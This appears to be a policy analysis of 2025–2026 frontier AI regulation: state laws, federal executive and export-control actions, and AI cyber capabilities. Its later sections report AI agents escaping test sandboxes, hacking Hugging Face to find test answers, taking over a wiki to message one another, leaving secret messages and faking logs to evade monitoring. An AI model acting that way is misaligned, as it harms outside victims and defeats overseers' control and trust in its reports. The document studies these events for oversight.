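Under the text that the Illinois Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer would hire an outside firm each year to audit it. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the result. The auditors would see unredacted documents, though the company could make them read sensitive ones on its premises or forbid note-taking. They would report whether the company had substantially complied, describe any material departures, and assess its internal controls.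 Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would publish a summary and a redacted copy.

An audit of this kind can show that a company didn't run a test it had promised, but it can't show whether the promised tests are adequate, because the auditor checks compliance with the statute and the company's own framework, and neither sets a level of acceptable risk. This is still an improvement on SB 53, under which the Attorney General relies largely on whistleblowers and the company's own disclosures to learn of violations.

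MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the wait until 2028 gives people in AI safety about a year and a half to build the expertise and organizations that the audits will need. The framework duty starts on the same date, presumably because auditors would have little to check without a framework. The delay will make little difference to companies that already publish a framework for California.

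*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the three laws and calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing particular tests or safeguards into a statute. It is less convincing against any limit on release, since SB 1047 would have set such a limit with a general standard of unreasonable risk and left the methods to the companies.

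CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws. Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced the Michigan bill, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

### The first year of SB 53

The documents that companies published in 2026 looked much like those from before SB 53, which accepts a system card as a transparency report. Anthropic and OpenAI had been issuing system cards for years. The frameworks have changed more. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes one developer's new Frontier Governance Framework, designed to satisfy all three states. If other developers do the same, the strictest state rule on each point will become the practice nationwide.

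A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations falls outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, however capable it is. Companies rarely disclose how many operations they used to train a model, so outsiders can only estimate which models the law covers.

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the watchdog group Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High risk in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level against a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods.

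Under Biden's order, the same disagreement would have had no legal significance because no law required OpenAI to follow its framework. SB 53 allowed a court to decide it. But the court would have to interpret a document that OpenAI wrote and can rewrite, and a company may have a better defense if its promises are unclear.

California's institutions were still taking shape at the end of the year. The law required the Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for incident reports and a confidential one for summaries of internal risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put the law into practice, still treated some basic matters as open that November, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. By then, one co-author had gone to work for the Office of Emergency Services, and another,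 Cuéllar, a leader of the original working group, had moved to Anthropic.

Singer and colleagues regard SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, and by that standard its definition of an incident is a serious weakness. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law didn't cover OpenAI's 2026 hacking incident, and that Wiener thought narrowing the earlier bill had been a mistake.

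Newsom responded to the year's incidents with an executive order on 18 September 2026. It directed agencies to speed up implementation of two new laws on auditors and to recommend stronger rules within two months. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, neither law requires AI developers to be audited. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verification organizations, with criteria for choosing them due by 1 May 2027. A company that uses one of these organizations can cite the audit in court if it is later sued, but the audit doesn't settle the case. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards from 2029.

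The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the governor's office on 18 November, went much further. Under them, California would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI without human input. SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed 780 days earlier, contained versions of two of these measures, shutdown plans and mandatory outside checks.

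These proposals have no legal force yet. As Moses notes, an ordinary California bill takes effect the following January, and taking effect sooner requires a two-thirds vote or another route such as the budget. A bill that passes in 2027 would normally apply from 1 January 2028. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign it.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

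All of these dates depend on Congress not preempting the state laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a conflicting state law. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

Before any of the three laws was signed, President Trump's 2025 budget bill contained provisions to stop states from regulating AI. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 at the start of July to remove them. Wiener announced his expanded version of SB 53 about a week later.

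Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025. According to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), it directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the agencies would have to persuade a court that a state law was invalid. SB 53 took effect on schedule, 21 days after the order. Moses lists California's laws among the targets of the Justice Department's AI litigation task force.

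In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to preempt state AI laws, and a draft bill to do so appeared in the House in June. Hochul still signed the final RAISE Act in March, and Pritzker still signed the Illinois law in July. By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted preemption, and the effective dates of all three laws had not changed. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect, and supporters of the House draft will then have to start again.

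## Finding and exploiting software flaws: the models of 2025 and 2026 and the federal response

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state were using Claude to break into organizations' networks. This real attack came before the most alarming test results in cybersecurity, whereas evidence about biological weapons has come mostly from tests and trials. The federal government responded in June 2026 with a voluntary review program and, ten days later, an order that took two of Anthropic's models offline.

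### Three possible dates for the capability

Anthropic published its account of the spying campaign on 13 November 2025. The hackers targeted about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each intrusion. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that didn't work and "secrets" that were already public. Some outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had released too little technical evidence for anyone to check its account.

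On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High if it could remove a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model met this threshold, as it had done with ChatGPT agent's High rating for biology.

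On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. It gave the model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable.

The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from two kinds of test. One is the "capture-the-flag" challenge, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

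Each of those challenges tests one skill, whereas a real intrusion combines many. The Institute therefore built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. It estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

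Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because it had no human defenders or defensive software and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The Institute gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access, but it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. The results may understate what an attacker who ran it for longer could achieve, because the model's performance was still improving with more computing time when it reached the Institute's limit.

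Mythos Preview failed to complete the Institute's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial control systems. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version, a month later, completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The rise from three to six completions on The Last Ones could be chance, but the success on Cooling Tower was new.

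According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the Institute estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that OpenAI had released Astra, the first model to reach the highest cybersecurity threshold in the company's framework.

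The lag in days depends on which event counts as the capability's arrival. A negative number again means the rule came first.

| Date of the rule | From the report on the spying campaign, 13 November 2025 | From the first High rating, 5 February 2026 | From Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties bind providers of new models, 2 August 2025 | −103 | −187 | −248 |
| SB 53 takes effect, 1 January 2026 | 49 | −35 | −96 |
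| US export-control order to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | 211 | 127 | 66 |
| EU enforcement powers begin, 2 August 2026 | 262 | 178 | 117 |

The April date is the best supported, because a government body measured the result and published its method. It also fits Biden's 2023 order, which referred to automated discovery and exploitation together. GPT-4 was poor at discovering flaws in 2024, but the Institute observed Mythos Preview both discovering and exploiting them.

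The November date is the better benchmark for anyone who thinks a law should take effect before people are harmed. By that standard, California's law was late and the EU's was on time, although the EU could not yet enforce the duties it imposed.

### What the rules could require of Mythos in April 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, SB 53 had been binding and enforceable for three months. If Anthropic had trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, it had to follow its own published framework, assess catastrophic risk and publish a transparency report. Restricting the release did not remove these duties, because SB 53 counts a model as deployed once a developer makes it available to a third party for use.

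The state could not have ordered Anthropic to withhold the model from the public or to show it to anyone in government. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also fits this danger poorly, since it covers cyberattacks only if a model carries them out unsupervised and they could cause mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage. The spying campaign would probably fall outside it because people made the main decisions. The attacks in the Institute's simulation come closer because nobody steered the model after the initial instruction, and a similar attack on a hospital network or a power company might qualify.

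The EU's rules fit better because the Code of Practice, which Anthropic had signed, requires every signatory to assess four risks, including large-scale cyberattack, whether or not a person directs the attack. Anthropic had to give the AI Office a report describing its tests and safeguards by the day it released a new model on the EU market. Whether the limited release of Mythos Preview counted would depend on whether Anthropic supplied the model to anyone in the EU. The Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August, and companies still don't need its approval before releasing a model.

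No federal law required Anthropic to tell the government anything about Mythos. Biden's order, had it still been in force, would have made the company report its red-team results if training the model took more than 10^26 operations, but it could not have delayed the release. Only voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation remained. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the center's agreements with developers cover national security risks, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons.

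So Anthropic alone decided who could use the model, and it chose caution. California and EU law would have allowed it to sell Mythos Preview to the public that same week if it had published or filed the required documents and could defend its safeguards.

### The order that Trump rejected and the one he signed

Anthropic's warning worried the White House. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Sacks added that there was some truth in Amodei's claim.

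Officials had an executive order ready by May. Trump called off the signing ceremony on 21 May, reportedly after several technology executives objected. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). According to Roll Call (2026), he worried that the order would get in the way of America's lead over China.

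Accounts of the rejected draft differ. The Next Web described a mandatory review lasting 90 days. The lobbying firm BGR (2026), which compared the two texts, found only two notable differences. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days of early access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, and it left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations. BGR would surely have listed a change from mandatory to voluntary review, so the draft was probably voluntary too. Roll Call reports that the administration considered mandatory reviews at some stage but dropped them.

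Trump signed the revised order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026, 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the following procedure:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how capable a model is at advanced cyber operations.
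2. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that description.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

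The order places the 30 days before a model's first release to any outside partner, which could be weeks earlier than a public launch. News reports often described the period as a review before public release. Officials later encouraged companies to share models that were close to public release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, so the distinction may matter less in practice.

The order also gave agencies 30 days to strengthen government networks and told prosecutors to prioritize hacking cases involving AI. It directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with companies to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested clearinghouse funding for the next fiscal year.

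Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. The administration had little choice about this limit, although commentators treated it as a promise. As Just Security explained, the president could not create a licensing system without a new law or an existing statute to base it on, and the order cites no such statute. A security executive quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* called voluntary review "the legal ceiling" on what a president can do without Congress.

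That claim is too broad. Biden had used the Defense Production Act to require reports, and nothing suggests that Trump couldn't have done the same. Section 3(c) also limits only Section 3. Another clause of the order leaves every department's existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department was about to use one of those powers.

### The export-control order of 12 June

In early June Anthropic announced two more models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It offered Fable 5 to the general public, with safeguards against misuse for hacking and other dangerous work. On 12 June the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before any foreign national could use either model, wherever that person lived, including its own foreign employees.

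Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. It published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) the same day. The government did not publish the letter, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

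The legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations enforced by Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which had surveyed AI companies under Biden's order. The Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The regulations let the bureau tell a particular company that it needs a license if its product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. The bureau does this by letter, with no proposed rule or comment period, so the restriction took effect as soon as Anthropic received the letter.

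The government had held this power for eight years but had never used it this way. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes two new claims in the letter. Earlier controls had covered a model's weights, but the letter seemed to cover the model itself. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau this authority, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the bureau lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

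The evidence behind the order was also disputed. According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use its ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor flaws that were already public, and that other companies' models could find them without any workaround. It added that the US government had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before launch.

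Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but some outsiders agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had read an analysis of the research and told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order. Mayer Brown, however, thought the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence services, but it called a license requirement covering every foreigner unprecedented.

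The government relaxed the order in two steps. In a second letter, on 26 June, it allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. On 30 June Lutnick announced on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* gives the same date. DW reported, based on a letter seen by Reuters, that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

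The order lasted 18 days and took a frontier model off the market, which SB 53 does not authorize and the EU could not yet do. Commerce acted quickly because it did not follow the usual procedure. It published no criteria, so other developers could not tell what would bring them a similar letter, and Anthropic said the letter it received gave no details of the danger. The company's statement said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that Congress had written into law.

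### What the agencies delivered by 1 August

On 26 June, before the voluntary framework existed, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models and, at the government's request, limited access to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI said that its new model did not cross the company's own highest risk threshold, and that it did not want this kind of process to become permanent. The administration agreed to a general release on 8 July, twelve days after the announcement.

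On Monday 3 August a White House official said that the framework was complete by the deadline. The official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order had classified the benchmark but not the framework. At a White House meeting the next day, officials let company representatives read the framework but not photograph or scan it. The companies present agreed to these terms, Fortune (2026) reported.

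The text is known only through people who were briefed on it. Axios reported on 4 August that it covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either criterion. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, and the models would stay in high-security environments with logs of who used them.

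Leaving out open models is a serious gap in a program about hacking. A developer can add safeguards to a closed model after release, or switch it off as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall open weights that thousands of people have already copied. The case for government review before release is therefore stronger for open models. The administration probably excluded them because the best American models are closed and because it wants American open models to spread.

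In September, after an OpenAI agent had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Axios reported that the framework also has no procedure for companies to report incidents publicly. People involved still did not know how to approach the government or who would review a model. According to one of them, the government's definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies that they would know one when they made it.

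An NSA official said in August that the agency wanted access to all models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). By then Trump had added another voluntary agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the end of September. It calls for independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

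The government formally met the deadline because a framework existed by 1 August, and the main companies accepted it. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has finished its benchmark, which models it has designated, or whether a review has changed any release.

### Is it licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the program is voluntary in name only because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion on the day OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6.

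Both are right about June and July. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but changed it at officials' request and waited for their approval. It is harder to judge whether the description still held in the autumn, because the government had made no further public use of export controls against a model and the reviews are secret. The arrangement also lacks much of what a licensing law normally contains, such as published criteria, a right of appeal and equal treatment of companies. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were deciding "company by company" who could have the newest models.

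Trump signed this order 498 days after he revoked the earlier one on his first day in office. The earlier order was weaker in some ways and stronger in others.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of human control | Cyberattack |
| Which models | More than 10^26 operations, a published figure | Those the NSA's director designates, by a classified test |
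| Duty of the developer | Report training plans, security and test results | None |
| What the government examines | The company's account of its own tests | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act of 1950 | No specific statute |
| First result | Mandatory survey after 88 days | Voluntary framework after 60 days |

For cybersecurity, testing the model is better than reading about a company's tests. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls the government benchmark a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than anything in Biden's order. A threshold based on measured ability can also catch a model trained with too little computing power to reach a threshold based on the number of training operations.

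A company can refuse to take part, however, and the order provides no review of help with biological weapons or of loss of control. The Congressional Research Service warned that the program would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the definition was too narrow, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. It suggested that Congress consider whether to require testing before release. A statute would also last longer, since, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out, a later president can undo executive measures as easily as this one made them.

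## Agents acting outside their tests, and the first use of the new laws in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a long task largely without supervision. Biden's order and the EU's AI Act had both listed loss of human control as a danger, at a time when there was less evidence for it than for the other dangers they listed. By July 2026, California and the EU both had laws in force whose text covered loss of control, and officials had to work out whether those laws applied to a real case.

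### What happened, and when it became public

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to hack only inside an isolated environment. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to look for them. OpenAI identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released.

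OpenAI dated the agents' escape to June and July, but Mission Local, which published Pho's article, reports that the company had detected irregular activity as early as May. Hugging Face caught the intrusion, shut it down and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a later Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had learned of it.

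OpenAI had already announced on 20 July that it had paused another unreleased model, which had left its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Within days of the Hugging Face announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken out. Anthropic's models had gained access to three outside organizations during testing. On 4 September Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident in May, in which its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. Later that month the European Commission confirmed that it knew of a further OpenAI incident, called "RubyGems".

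The Hugging Face attack became public within weeks because the victim noticed it and published its findings. The wiki takeover took about four months to become public; the site was dormant and probably had nobody watching it. California's and the EU's deadlines for reporting an incident start when the developer becomes aware of it, which is the date outsiders are least able to check.

### The laws were early by the calendar

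OpenAI's o1 had tried to disable a monitoring mechanism in a staged test in 2024. The Hugging Face attack was different because nobody had asked for it and it harmed another company. Counted from 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face published its notice, the lags are as follows:

| Date of the rule | Lag in days |
|---|---|
| EU duties bind providers of new models, 2 August 2025 | −348 |
| SB 53 takes effect, 1 January 2026 | −196 |
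| EU enforcement powers begin, 2 August 2026 | 17 |
| New York and Illinois require incident reports, 1 January 2027 | 169 |

On these figures, California's law took effect more than six months before the event. The EU's duties also took effect before it, but its powers took effect just after. These lags don't show whether each rule's wording covers the event, which turned out to matter much more than the timing.

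### SB 53's incident test

If the Hugging Face attack had counted as a "critical safety incident" under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services by 5 August at the latest. The law recognizes four types of incident:

| Type of incident in SB 53 | Does the Hugging Face attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or injury | No |
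| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No; the reported harm was far below the law's threshold |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | There was a loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

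The first three types require harm, so none of them applies here. The requirement is odd for the third type, because the law names loss of control as a danger but requires a report only after someone has been hurt. The definition covers an agent that causes a single minor injury but not one that breaks into a company and copies its database.

The fourth type does not require an injury, and it fits the incident more closely than most of the public debate suggested. In late August the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking logs is a good example of deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring.

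Read literally, SB 53's exclusion for evaluations wouldn't apply to OpenAI's test, although KQED reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute excludes deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, and nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted its models to deceive it. The exclusion makes sense for an experiment like one in April, when a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message, and it did. Developers should be able to run such experiments without reporting every success to the state.

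The remaining obstacle is the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the statute doesn't specify how to measure an increase in risk. A court might see the attack, which hundreds of agents joined, as a step toward an unsupervised cyberattack on a hospital or a power grid. It might equally decide that agents looking for the answers to a test are far from killing 50 people or doing a billion dollars of damage.

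### What the emergency office decided

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The Office didn't change its view when METR and Redwood later published their findings about the logs. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

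This defense has some merit, because AI companies suffer the same break-ins and stolen passwords as everyone else, and a duty to report them all would make the few important reports hard to find. But hardly anyone was asking for such a broad duty. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident the AI company is the victim, whereas here its models carried out the attack. California law already makes companies disclose certain data breaches, so a company in Hugging Face's position may have to disclose that it was hacked, even though the developer of the model that hacked it does not have to report anything.

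The narrow definition also leaves the state unable to count such events. The developer first judges whether an incident qualifies, and if it decides the incident doesn't, the state isn't told. KQED points out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how many companies have had similar escapes and kept quiet. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A year without incident reports could mean that the companies had nothing to report, that the law didn't require them to report what happened, or that they broke the law.

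### Investigations under other laws

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, still opened an investigation of OpenAI. A binding agreement from 2025 gave him more power over the company than SB 53 did. His office had helped clear OpenAI's corporate restructuring under that agreement, which included security commitments such as an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a report from Politico, quotes him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He also said he was watching whether the wider industry complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, but he did not list SB 53.

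An agreement of that kind binds only the company that signed it, so it would not help against Anthropic or Meta, whose incidents were similar. SB 53 may still matter to the case in another way. It requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, and failing to control a model in testing might violate a commitment in that framework.

States with no frontier AI law also got involved. In August, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding transparency, and Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall then opened his own investigation. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* summarizes the letter and describes an experimental model as "released" by OpenAI in July. OpenAI was testing the model internally, and the difference matters because many of the requirements in frontier AI laws begin when a developer releases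 a model.

In September, a private plaintiff sued OpenAI, arguing that it was responsible for its agents' conduct and asking a court to stop them from hacking again, and OpenAI called the suit without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Criminal law is a less promising route because the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

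The advantage of these general laws over SB 53 is that they don't depend on a death toll or a definition of catastrophic risk. Their weakness is that officials have to know about an incident before they can investigate it, and SB 53's reporting duty was supposed to inform them. In July the state learned of the attack from the announcements by Hugging Face and OpenAI. Outside investigators later examined the attack on OpenAI's terms. They covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response.

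### Attempts to change SB 53

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August, a month after its announcement. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), it was the first major developer to do so, and it had opposed the bill a year earlier. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

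OpenAI proposed to define a serious incident as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. This improves on SB 53 because it doesn't require injury and would have covered the Hugging Face attack. But it would probably miss several of the other incidents. A dormant wiki may hold nothing confidential, and a model that posts to GitHub without permission may not have bypassed anyone else's security. In both cases the developer has lost control of a model, which is arguably what a regulator most needs to know. A definition based on the developer's loss of control would cover both, though it would need a minimum threshold to exclude trivial malfunctions.

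Anthropic made a different proposal in an October letter to Newsom, arguing that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks, according to a Politico report cited in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026). This would restore part of SB 1047, which Wiener believes would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

None of this changed SB 53 in 2026. OpenAI's request came ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing ordinary bills. At an oversight hearing on 27 October, Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package as soon as lawmakers returned. Newsom's office answered the criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". In practice, updating the law requires a new statute. In November, Singer and colleagues' list of what California had yet to do still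 included getting the government enough information about serious incidents.

An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would apply from 1 January 2028. By that route, a rule that clearly covers this kind of event would have a lag of at least 534 days, compared with −196 days for the rule that was in force.

### The AI Office's first requests

The EU AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then, and that the requests showed the Office now expected providers to have used the time to prepare. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions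 about their duties under Article 55.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, wouldn't name the companies. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports her saying that some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. In October she said the requests covered external evaluation, the monitoring of how models are used, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

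The questions that followed were about the incidents themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

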